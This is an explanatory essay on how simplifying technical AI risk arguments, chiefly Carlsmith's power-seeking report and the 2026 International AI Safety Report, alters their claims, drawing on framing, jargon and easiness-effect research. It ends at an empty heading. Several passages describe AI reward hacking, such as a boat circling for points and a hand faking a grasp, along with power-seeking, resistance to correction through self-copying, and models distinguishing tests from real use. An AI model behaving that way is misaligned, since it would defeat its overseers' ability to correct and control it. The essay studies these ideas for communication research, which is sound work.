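# How simplifying technical AI risk arguments for general audiences changes what they convey

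## What a technical argument about AI risk contains

AI risk communication means explaining the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) to people who do not work on it. Researchers, company executives, campaigners, journalists and sceptics all take part, and the harms they discuss range from biased hiring software and lost jobs to human extinction. The case for the gravest harms usually exists first as a long document that specialists write for one another, full of definitions and conditions. A newspaper column or a two-minute video has no room for most of that, so its creator has to cut some parts and reword others. The result may summarise the original well, or it may make a stronger, weaker or different claim. Readers need to know what the original contains to tell which has happened.

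A technical argument about AI risk starts with stated premises about how developers build AI systems and how those systems behave, and draws a conclusion about harm. It also has a mechanism (how one premise causally leads to the next), conditions under which the premises apply, a scope (which harms the conclusion covers, and over what period), and evidence. Many such arguments also include probabilities.

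Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out all of these parts explicitly. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to work out how seriously to take the danger. He released a first version in April 2021.

### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans but models only the board, so it is not an APS system.

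The table gives Carlsmith's six premises in plain words, all for the period up to 2070, with the probability he assigned to each in 2021. The last column gives the answers of a group of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) to the same questions, from Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
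|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
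| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | 1% |

Each percentage assumes that every premise above it is true, so Carlsmith can multiply them. The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 0.05. The 40% beside premise 5 is his estimate of the chance that humanity loses power to AI if power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The chance that all of the first five premises are true, including that loss of power, is the product of the first five numbers, a little over 5%.

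The breakdown also shows where people disagree. Someone who saw only the bottom row would take the superforecasters for milder versions of Carlsmith. In fact they were more worried than he was about the first three premises: they thought it likelier that APS systems will arrive, and likelier that safe ones will be much harder to build. They parted from him over how much damage would follow and whether it would spread to everyone. On premise 6 the gap may not be about prediction at all, since, as Carlsmith remarks, whether permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. (The forecasters' 1% is their direct answer to the overall question. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%.)

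Specialists also differ in how they divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a different list, which has misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims and adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

### The mechanism

Premises 3 to 5 contain most of the causal argument, which depends on a few technical ideas that recur throughout the public debate.

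Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary failure. A trading program that tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price has failed without being misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation. The everyday phrase "the AI went wrong" covers both, but this argument concerns only misalignment.

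One way training can go wrong is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its developers use in training or testing without doing the task they intended. In one experiment, developers rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Carlsmith grants that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems. He is more concerned about work that people cannot check. In another of his examples, human raters judged how well a system grasped an object, and it learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to grasp it. Even a perfect measure might not be enough. If every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and the error will show only when someone moves the arrow.

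Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because doing so helped with either goal. Carlsmith draws only limited conclusions from this, because the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and the experimenters were not trying to discourage the behaviour. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, for instance if training produces systems that have bad objectives but never consider plans that involve seizing power.

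Misalignment is not always dangerous on a large scale. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the system is not trying to stop anyone from correcting it. People lose control of a system when they can no longer correct or stop it. Carlsmith's example is a system that has made so many copies of itself that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer to remove them all.

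The last idea is existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as human extinction or any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost any say in what happens to them could count. His conclusion therefore doesn't specify how many people would die.

### Conditions and scope

The 5% covers only existential catastrophes that happen by 2070, are caused by misaligned AI systems that seek power, and follow a path on which all six premises hold. Carlsmith calls the figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that. He leaves out cases in which AI gives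 the wrong people too much power. Such a limit can leave out much of the risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 6% through loss of control and about 12% through all routes that involve artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level breadth). Both figures assume that someone develops AGI by 2070.

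Carlsmith also wrote that readers should hold his numbers "very lightly". Multiplying his low-end guesses for every premise gave about 0.1%, and multiplying his high-end guesses gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then raised it slightly to 4%. He called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

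By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. In November 2025, when he left for the AI company Anthropic, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building destroys the entire future of the human species (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The 2025 statement has no end date and is not limited to the six premises, so it does not show how far his view of the original question has moved since 2022.

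The method is also disputed. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% probability of catastrophe means 95% confidence that none will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. He suspected what some forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and they find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, so each added premise lowers the product whether or not it should. Carlsmith had listed these biases himself. He replied that using few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, has the opposite fault of hiding how many separate things have to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak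 check, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

### Evidence of very different kinds

Carlsmith's evidence for premise 1 was a set of forecasts that varied with how the question was asked. In a 2017 survey, AI experts gave a median chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the form of the question, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. They gave 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year. Premise 2 rests mainly on a general argument that planning is useful. Carlsmith qualifies this argument because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need a human ability because humans use it for the task. The evidence for premise 3 is the experiments on boats and grasping hands, which show that training can produce unintended behaviour. But the premise is about how much harder safe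 systems are to build than unsafe ones that look fine, and a boat that circles in plain view is weak evidence for that. Carlsmith supported premises 4 and 5 mostly with judgment and some history. For example, nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, which is a reason to expect that people would also respond to early AI disasters.

Some steps of the argument are therefore better supported than others, and its most memorable evidence concerns only one of them. Carlsmith's examples also date from the time of GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, so anyone who repeats the argument now has to check each premise against what has happened since.

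### Argument force and persuasive effect

Argument force is how strongly the premises and evidence support the conclusion, whoever is listening. Persuasive effect is how much an audience's beliefs or priorities change after it hears a message. Either can be high when the other is low.

Bensinger gives a case where more force probably meant less persuasion. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years was at least 10%, and that he could defend at least 1% with more confidence still. A lower bound is easier to support than a best guess, because the same evidence has less to carry. But readers, Bensinger complained, never learn what the writer actually expects, and they come away anchored to the lowest number in the range. (He was reporting his impression of readers. He had not tested any.)

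Someone might explain instrumental convergence by saying that humans crave power, so intelligent machines will too. This version may well persuade more listeners than the original, because everyone has met ambitious people and it requires no new concept, but it is a worse argument. Sceptics can reply that plenty of intelligent people show no wish to dominate anyone, or that human ambition is a product of evolution, which machines do not share. Carlsmith takes both replies seriously, but notes that some versions of the second miss his actual claim, which is that power is useful for reaching almost any objective. He writes that most people will not found a company in the hope of a billion dollars, yet most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount. A speaker who replaces his reason with the one about human nature can no longer answer sceptics this way.

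Researchers who show people a message and then ask how worried they are can measure how persuasive the message is, but someone has to examine the premises to judge whether its argument is good.

### Five ways of changing an argument

People who retell an argument like Carlsmith's change it in five main ways. Retellings of his report, some by Carlsmith himself, provide examples.

- They change words. In the report an existential catastrophe "drastically reduces" the value of the futures open to civilisation. In a talk in March 2022, Carlsmith described existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future, which is easier to grasp and also more absolute.
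- They use analogies. Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* offers an even shorter version, in which humanity is building something like a second advanced species and playing with a hotter fire than before.
- They select an outcome. Carlsmith chose power-seeking AI out of everything that AI might do to the world, and a journalist who writes "extinction" where he wrote "existential catastrophe" narrows the choice again.
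- They cut premises. The opening paragraph of a public *Summary* of his argument goes from AI systems that can run companies to the disempowerment of humanity without the premise about incentives. Leaving out a premise can also change the arithmetic.
- They restate numbers. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a condensed version for a wider readership, gives advanced AI a "roughly 5% chance" of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's 5% was for a single path to that catastrophe, the one on which all six premises hold.

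## Why a balanced account of AI's effects is hard to give

Carlsmith wrote a long report about one danger. A speaker who is asked what AI will do to the world could instead try to cover everything: work, science and medicine, biased decisions, privacy, mental health, fraud, weapons and loss of control. Lack of space makes this hard, but even with unlimited time the speaker would have to decide what comes first, and the evidence alone doesn't settle that.

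### Effects with no common scale

The table lists five kinds of harm covered in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The evidence column condenses the report's summary of work published before December 2025. The third column only suggests what someone might count.

| Harm | Evidence | Possible unit | Who suffers it |
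|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Many documented cases, little systematic data on how common or severe they are | Money lost, people targeted | Fraud victims; for the images, mostly women and girls |
| Lost work | No effect on overall employment; some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in a few occupations, such as writing | Jobs, wages | People starting a career |
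| Weaker judgment, loneliness | Early signs that relying on AI weakens critical thinking; more loneliness among a small share of people who use AI companions | Test scores, symptoms | Users |
| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | Chance of an attack, deaths | Potentially anyone |
| Loss of control | Mostly laboratory studies, modelling and theory; systems at that time lacked the necessary capabilities | Chance of a catastrophe | Potentially everyone, including future generations |

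To rank these rows, a speaker has to compare harms measured in different units and decide, for example, how many lost first jobs are as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a biological attack. The speaker also has to decide how much to discount a harm because the evidence for it is theoretical, and whether to put people alive now ahead of people who might live in 2100. Two careful readers could agree on every cell of the table and still rank the rows in opposite orders if one sorts by strength of evidence and the other by the worst that could happen. The first method puts fraud near the top and loss of control at the bottom, and the second roughly reverses that order.

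Refusing to rank AI's effects doesn't make an account balanced. If a speaker has five minutes and gives each of five effects one minute, listeners may take equal time as a sign of equal importance, a ranking that few people would defend. Benefits make balance harder to achieve because they often come from the same ability as the harms. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that write working code also help people create malware.

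### Audiences with different examples in mind

Listeners also mean different things by "AI". In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI, using interviews, 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. All the articles and posts contained a term related to AI.

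Researchers ran topic models on newspaper and Twitter text about AI. The models identified recurring subjects from how words were used, and the researchers labeled each subject after reading the words most closely associated with it. The subjects include vacuums, cancer, surgery, the military, the Hollywood strike, hate speech and existential risk (whose closest words are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out"). Newspapers wrote relatively more about components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, and Twitter users wrote relatively more about social issues, such as European law. Someone who knows AI from cancer treatment and someone who knows it from stories about racial bias may therefore understand the same sentence about its effects very differently.

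The interviews were with people who work in AI. There were 57, of which 30 took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times. Anthis and colleagues identified four challenges that these professionals faced:

- Keeping up. Marco, who worked on AI policy, said in 2023 that he had difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend".
- Communicating across groups, including relatives, clients, executives and other departments.
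- Assigning responsibility for harm. Simon, a salesman, described systems made of "bits on bits on bits on bits", for which no one is fully accountable. Manish, a developer, said developers could not hide behind their data, but blaming the data was the commonest answer.
- Weighing trade-offs, for example between accuracy and fairness, or between personalisation and privacy. Some denied that any existed. Davood argued that customers would not use an untrustworthy model, so doing the right thing and making money never conflict.

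A balanced account of AI's effects would require doing all four at once, and people with years in the field struggled with each one separately.

The conversations with relatives are the clearest cases of simplification. Meera told her family that she sells data and gets money for it. Deepak, a data scientist, let his family believe that he does something like software engineering, as several of his uncles do, and pointed out that he too spends the day on a laptop. From either explanation, a family learns roughly what it may want to know, that the speaker has a job and what kind it is, but nothing about AI. That omission is harmless in describing a career, but the same kind of simplification would remove almost all of an argument about AI risk.

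Even with their expertise, interviewees who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks. Another participant, Sergio, said that he switches off completely when he hears "catastrophic" or any other big-sounding word, so a speaker who included the gravest risks for completeness might lose his attention for the rest. These observations come from a small and unusual group recruited through LinkedIn. All the participants spoke English, half lived in the United States, and one researcher coded all the interviews.

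Anthis and colleagues argue that people cope with this complexity by using frames, which are simple schemas for interpreting a subject, and lose details in the process. For instance, academic work on human-AI interaction treats the user's involvement and the machine's autonomy as separate dimensions, which yields four roles for AI: tool, servant, assistant and mediator. The interviewees mostly placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. The researchers warn that a nuanced message may therefore not spread easily.

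They also warn that a simplified message may backfire. Someone might say that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is coming, so governments must regulate the industry strictly. If listeners repeat only the first half, they may excite investors and speed up the development that the speaker wanted to slow. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated slowing AI down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start the company.

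The example doesn't quite fit the mechanism. An entrepreneur could read Yudkowsky's whole argument, including the conclusion, and disagree with it, in which case nothing was lost in simplification. Altman's remark suggests that warnings can attract people to a technology, but not that shorter warnings do so more than longer ones. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure the effects of frames, and they present both warnings as plausible mechanisms for other researchers to test.

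### Two hundred pages of balance

Bengio and colleagues had far more room than Meera. Their *International AI Safety Report* runs to 220 pages, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It has eight sections on risk, each about five to eight pages long: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy. Loss of control gets slightly more pages than any other risk. The report groups the risks by cause (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on whole societies), which avoids ranking them by importance. It also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and notes that economists disagree about how far AI will reduce employment.

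Even so, the 2026 edition leaves out a great deal, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. It focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because scientific understanding is weakest there and partly because other bodies cover the rest. The summary covers benefits in one paragraph. The report states these choices openly, and they are easy to defend, but a reader who only looked at the headings could conclude that experts no longer worry about bias.

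The three-page executive summary still covers all eight risks, in a few sentences each, and keeps most of the doubts, including the statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. A short text can therefore keep both the range of risks and the uncertainty about them, as some even shorter formats designed for balance also try to do.

The shorter versions for the public changed more. The press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) has six highlights. None deals with jobs or human autonomy, and loss of control comes in only indirectly, through models that can tell a test from real use. The full report says AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In the press release, the tasks take "multiple hours" and the word "reliably" is missing. Both statements can be true, since a system that nearly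 always finishes a half-hour task may sometimes finish one that takes several hours. But a reader of the press release sees only the longer time, and doesn't learn that the full report called agents reliable on tasks of about half an hour.

Two news articles made similar changes:

- Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an article with an interview in a publication about AI, mentioned a wide range of risks in one sentence, from deepfakes to job loss. It then reported that AI's scientific progress had "heightened the threat" of new biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues had written that it "heightened concerns". They based this on companies that could not rule out that their models would help novices, which is a good reason for concern but does not establish how much the threat has grown.
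- In heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the English version of an article from a German technology news site, AI "is increasingly impairing" people's ability to make informed decisions. The original verb was "may affect". The next sentence refers to "initial findings", so an attentive reader could still recover some of the doubt. The article also turned some signs of lower demand in certain occupations, "such as writing", into a decline in entry-level positions across creative professions.

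Each retelling here is firmer than the original. The examples are too few to show how journalists in general treated the report, and they don't show what readers believed afterwards. In the two cases about biological weapons and informed decisions, the writer made the claim firmer by replacing only a word or two in a sentence otherwise close to the source.

Bengio, who chaired the 2026 report, told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power against their opponents. Neither subject has its own section in the report.

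In July 2026 the United Nations published a wider survey, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. It covers opportunities as well as risks across seven domains, including human rights, the environment, health, education and culture. On the web page that introduces the report, the panel gives a single "central warning", that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Someone who reads only that page learns that the report covers seven domains, but learns the panel's view of only one problem.

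### "About five words"

One argument for brevity is that the more people need to act together, the less detail they can share. Raymond Arnold made it in *You Get About Five Words* (2019), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. A person who talks to one colleague for three hours every workday, at 100 words a minute, says about 4.3 million words in a year, and the colleague can ask questions. Ten colleagues might all read 200,000 words. A hundred people will not read the same books, so they share only about as much as several blog posts contain. A thousand people might share one post. For larger groups, Arnold wrote, "You have about five words."

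The post begins with a warning that all its numbers are "made up and/or sketchily sourced". Even the figure of five words was not firm. The web address of the version on another forum still has the title *you have four words*, and the alternatives included "less than seven". Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post, agreed that the more people you address, the less you can tell them, but he asked why the limit should be five and not ten, and whether it starts at hundreds of people or millions. The post also has the problem it describes, because its title contains "about five" but omits the warning. Filan noticed that this makes the number the easiest thing to take away.

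Arnold returned to the question in *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026), where he credits the original idea to Catherine Olsson. He guesses that a message to people who are not trying to understand it has to fit into working memory, which holds perhaps four to seven "chunks" of information. When they pass it on, it has to fit again alongside a point of their own. In his AI example, "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" becomes "AI will kill us", or just "AI doom". (ML is machine learning, the method behind current AI systems.) The shorter versions no longer specify a kind of AI, and "AI doom" could refer to almost anything bad.

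When Filan pressed him, Arnold conceded that five chunks are more than five words, because a familiar phrase can count as one chunk. He also allowed that a speaker can use the five words to persuade people to read more, and that the limit no longer applies to those who do. A commenter added a story about a Catalan protest song whose Polish version warned that people can use the language of liberation to oppress others. Polish protesters took up the song but largely skipped the warning. If the story is right, they had the whole song and kept the part that suited them, so a shortage of words was not the problem.

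None of this is a measurement, and Arnold's argument is about coordination, while much public explanation has a different purpose. A newspaper reader can understand a thousand-word article about AI whether or not anyone else has read it. The limit would matter more for a campaign that needs thousands of people to repeat the same demand. Even the 22-word statement on extinction that AI scientists and executives signed in 2023 is long by that standard. A five-word limit also doesn't determine which words to choose, since "AI will kill us" and "AI will take entry-level jobs" both fit.

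### Whether weak points dilute strong ones

There is also a psychological argument for leaving things out. Psychologists have found that irrelevant information makes people less confident in a conclusion. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley called this the dilution effect in 1981, after studying predictions about other people's behaviour. Communicators sometimes take it to mean that weak points weaken strong ones. Campaigners worried about either extinction or biased hiring software would then do better not to mention the other.

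An experiment that Shanteau published in 1975 shows the effect clearly. Participants knew that one box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and that another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, replacing each one, and asked after every two beads how likely it was that they came from the mostly white box. The first two were white. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the correct answer is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. The next two pairs each had one white and one red bead. Such a pair is equally likely from either box, so the answer should have stayed at 84%. The participants' average estimate was 69% after the first pair, already too low, and fell to 64% and then 61% after the next two.

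Other researchers have replicated the effect many times, but its size and even its direction depend on the extra information. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded from two experiments that irrelevant details weaken predictions based on a category when they make a person seem less typical of it, and can strengthen them when they make the person seem more typical. If something similar happens with AI, a story about deepfake fraud might make a warning about loss of control more convincing, because both fit the idea of a dangerous technology.

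*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* gives another explanation, with an experiment on product information. In conversation, people assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so they give weight to details that deserve none. On this account, a speaker might reduce the effect by explaining why each item is mentioned, for instance by saying that biased hiring software is a separate problem and not evidence about extinction.

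These experiments concern beads, strangers and products, so they don't show what happens when someone lists the effects of AI. The comparison is also imperfect because the extra beads were irrelevant to the only question participants had to answer, whereas the relevance of AI's other effects depends on what the audience is trying to decide. Bias in hiring software, for example, has little bearing on the chance of human extinction but is quite relevant to whether a government should regulate AI. Participants would have judged more accurately if the experimenter had stopped after two white beads. But a speaker who leaves out bias or extinction, while perhaps making the remaining point more persuasive, gives listeners less information for ranking the dangers themselves.

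## Replacing technical terms with everyday words

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, advises readers of its guide *How to discuss AI Risks* to "skip the jargon", meaning technical terms that outsiders don't know or know in another sense. The Center would replace "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". It sums up its case in two sentences, saying that many experts believe people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control what those AIs do.

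*KISS AI Safety*, a LessWrong post named after the engineers' motto "Keep It Simple, Stupid", gives a four-sentence pitch: Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build machines smarter than people. Nobody understands how these machines work. The evidence so far is that they "lie, cheat and manipulate". If that stays true, people will either lose control of their future or all die. The author doesn't mind specialists using terms like "instrumental convergence" among themselves, but thinks the public never needs them. The author says they have tried the pitch and that it works even on non-technical people, but mentions no formal test.

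The post also claims that climate change is harder to explain, and challenges readers to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. A commenter did so, explaining that carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared, so energy from the sun gets in more easily than it gets out, and the temperature rises until the two balance, much as water rises in a sink with a partly blocked drain. This explanation uses hardly any jargon but still includes a mechanism, which the AI pitch lacks. The pitch goes straight from machines that lie to the death of everyone. The idea that a system with almost any goal has reasons to seek resources and keep running could have connected the two, but it disappeared along with its technical name. The author could have kept the idea without the name by adding one sentence.

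### What jargon does to readers

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a text feels to read. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, explain that people tend to dislike mental effort and transfer the dislike to whatever they are reading about. In earlier experiments they summarise, jargon made readers less interested in scientific topics and more inclined to resist the information. Adding definitions did not prevent the resistance, so keeping a technical term and explaining it may not be enough.

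Shulman and Bullock tested whether jargon still makes messages harder to read in a crisis. In March and April 2020, as most American states were going into lockdown, 393 people in the United States read a message about COVID-19, flood risk or federal policy on emergencies. Half of the messages contained 20 technical terms, and the other half used simpler words or explanations instead. On a seven-point scale, jargon lowered the reported ease of reading by 0.74 for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, but had no detectable effect for COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock conclude that people who urgently want information will put up with hard words.

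That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The difference between COVID-19 and floods was not quite statistically significant, although the one between COVID-19 and emergency policy was. Familiarity could also explain the result, since pandemic terms were already common in the news.

The results on persuasion fit the usual advice less well, because jargon affected credibility in two opposing ways. By making the texts harder to read, it lowered the credibility of the flood message by 0.16 points and of the policy message by 0.22. But when the researchers held ease of reading constant, jargon raised credibility by 0.35, perhaps because it sounds expert. Adding the two effects gives a small net gain in credibility for both messages. So the experiment is better evidence that jargon makes texts harder to read than that it makes them less convincing.

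The case for plain words is stronger when the aim is understanding. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) used papers from PNAS, a scientific journal that asks authors for a summary for non-specialists as well as the usual abstract. Markowitz had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write simpler summaries of the same papers. Participants understood the science better after reading the simpler versions, and described it in more detail in their own words. In a separate experiment, 274 people judged the writers of the simpler summaries more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent.

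Markowitz also found that scientists are not very good at writing plainly. Across 34,584 papers, their summaries for non-specialists were only slightly easier to read than their abstracts, averaging 12.96 compared with 12.49 on a standard readability scale where higher scores mean easier text.

### Experts who do not know the terms

Many people who work on AI are unfamiliar with specialist terms from AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) and 33% for the alignment problem, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical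 method. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

A small rewording changes a finding in Field's own abstract, which says that 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. At least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it. Anyone who repeats the abstract's wording will make AI experts seem more ignorant of the concept than Field found them to be.

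Many respondents accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. This statement is only a rough version of instrumental convergence, which is a claim about useful means rather than drives. But the result suggests that a communicator can discuss the subject with experts without first teaching them the term.

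Respondents who knew the term were also somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (the correlation was −0.23). Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It could equally be that people who already worry about AI then read about it, and about a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety. Field also had participants read a short passage. Some read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and others read a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, Russell's warning should have changed opinions more, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

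### The easiness effect

Plain wording may also make readers too confident. Readers of easy science texts agree more with the claims, trust their own judgment more and feel less need of an expert, which researchers call the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes how Scharrer and others first studied it. Participants read short arguments for causal claims about medical issues, some full of technical terms and others with familiar words in their place. They showed this effect even though both versions dealt with the same complex issue and required expert knowledge to judge soundly.

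This design separates the strength of an argument from its effect on readers. Replacing a technical term with an everyday word does not strengthen the evidence for a claim, so if readers become more convinced, the change in wording is the cause.

In 2021 Scharrer and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs when people already have an opinion. They recruited 43 students at German universities who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts of roughly 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activity (methane emissions and the clearing of forests), and two attributed it to natural causes (solar activity and changes in the Earth's orbit). One text of each kind was easy and the other difficult. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7.

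| Text | Agreement before reading | Agreement after reading | Trust in own judgment | Wish to consult an expert | Author's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cause, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | 4.56 | 3.88 | 5.40 |
| Human cause, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | 3.51 | 4.86 | 3.95 |
| Natural cause, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | 3.35 | 4.67 | 3.26 |
| Natural cause, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 4.40 | 3.02 |

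When texts agreed with what students already believed, easy wording raised their ratings of trust in their own judgment by about one point, lowered their ratings of wanting an expert by about one point, and made the author seem much more credible. When the texts contradicted their beliefs, none of these differences was statistically significant. Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording sways people only towards claims that fit their beliefs.

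Across all four texts, wording had a large effect on the author's credibility (a partial eta squared of 0.31) and on readers' agreement after reading, trust in their own judgment and wish for an expert (0.14 or 0.15 each). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after setting aside the others. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

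The ratings students gave before reading make the conclusion about agreement less secure. For human causes, the "easiness effect" came from the difficult text, which lowered agreement by half a point, while the easy text left it almost unchanged. For natural causes, the easy text raised agreement by half a point and the difficult text hardly changed it. In both cases, agreement changed by about half a point more in the claim's favour with the easy text than with the difficult one, whether or not students already believed the claim. The other ratings, which students gave only after reading, fit the researchers' conclusion better. The study had 43 participants, too few to rely heavily on either interpretation.

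Videos can produce a similar effect. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed animated summaries of four psychology studies to 179 students who did not study psychology. Some saw videos based on the original scientific abstracts, and the rest saw versions based on plain-language summaries. The plain versions were easier to understand (5.68 against 5.13 out of 7) and seemed more credible (5.16 against 4.56, a medium effect, partial eta squared 0.07). They also made students more confident that they could evaluate the research, but the effect was small (0.03), and the average confidence with the plain versions was still only 3.52, below the middle of the scale. Students who saw the plain versions felt no more able to make a decision without further information, and were just as interested in finding out more.

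Before reading the summaries, some students watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it, but the video made no measurable difference. In earlier studies, telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Salzmann and colleagues report that researchers have found the easiness effect in medicine, climate policy, technology, social psychology and educational research. Neither their review nor the earlier one by Scharrer and colleagues mentions an experiment that used texts about AI risk. Applying the effect to such texts is therefore an extrapolation, though it seems reasonable because the effect has appeared across quite different subjects. If it does apply, a plainly worded warning would leave some readers surer of their opinion and less interested in checking it than the same warning in technical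 language would.

The same would be true of a plainly worded dismissal. In Field's survey, 35% of the experts agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." It is easy to understand, but whether it is true depends on technical questions about what future systems will be able to do.

Readers take the ease of a text as a sign of how easy the subject is, so a writer who has put everything into everyday words may have to tell them that specialists still disagree about the subject. Clear writing remains worthwhile, because a difficult text can make people doubt a claim that is true and well supported.

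### Everyday words that change the claim

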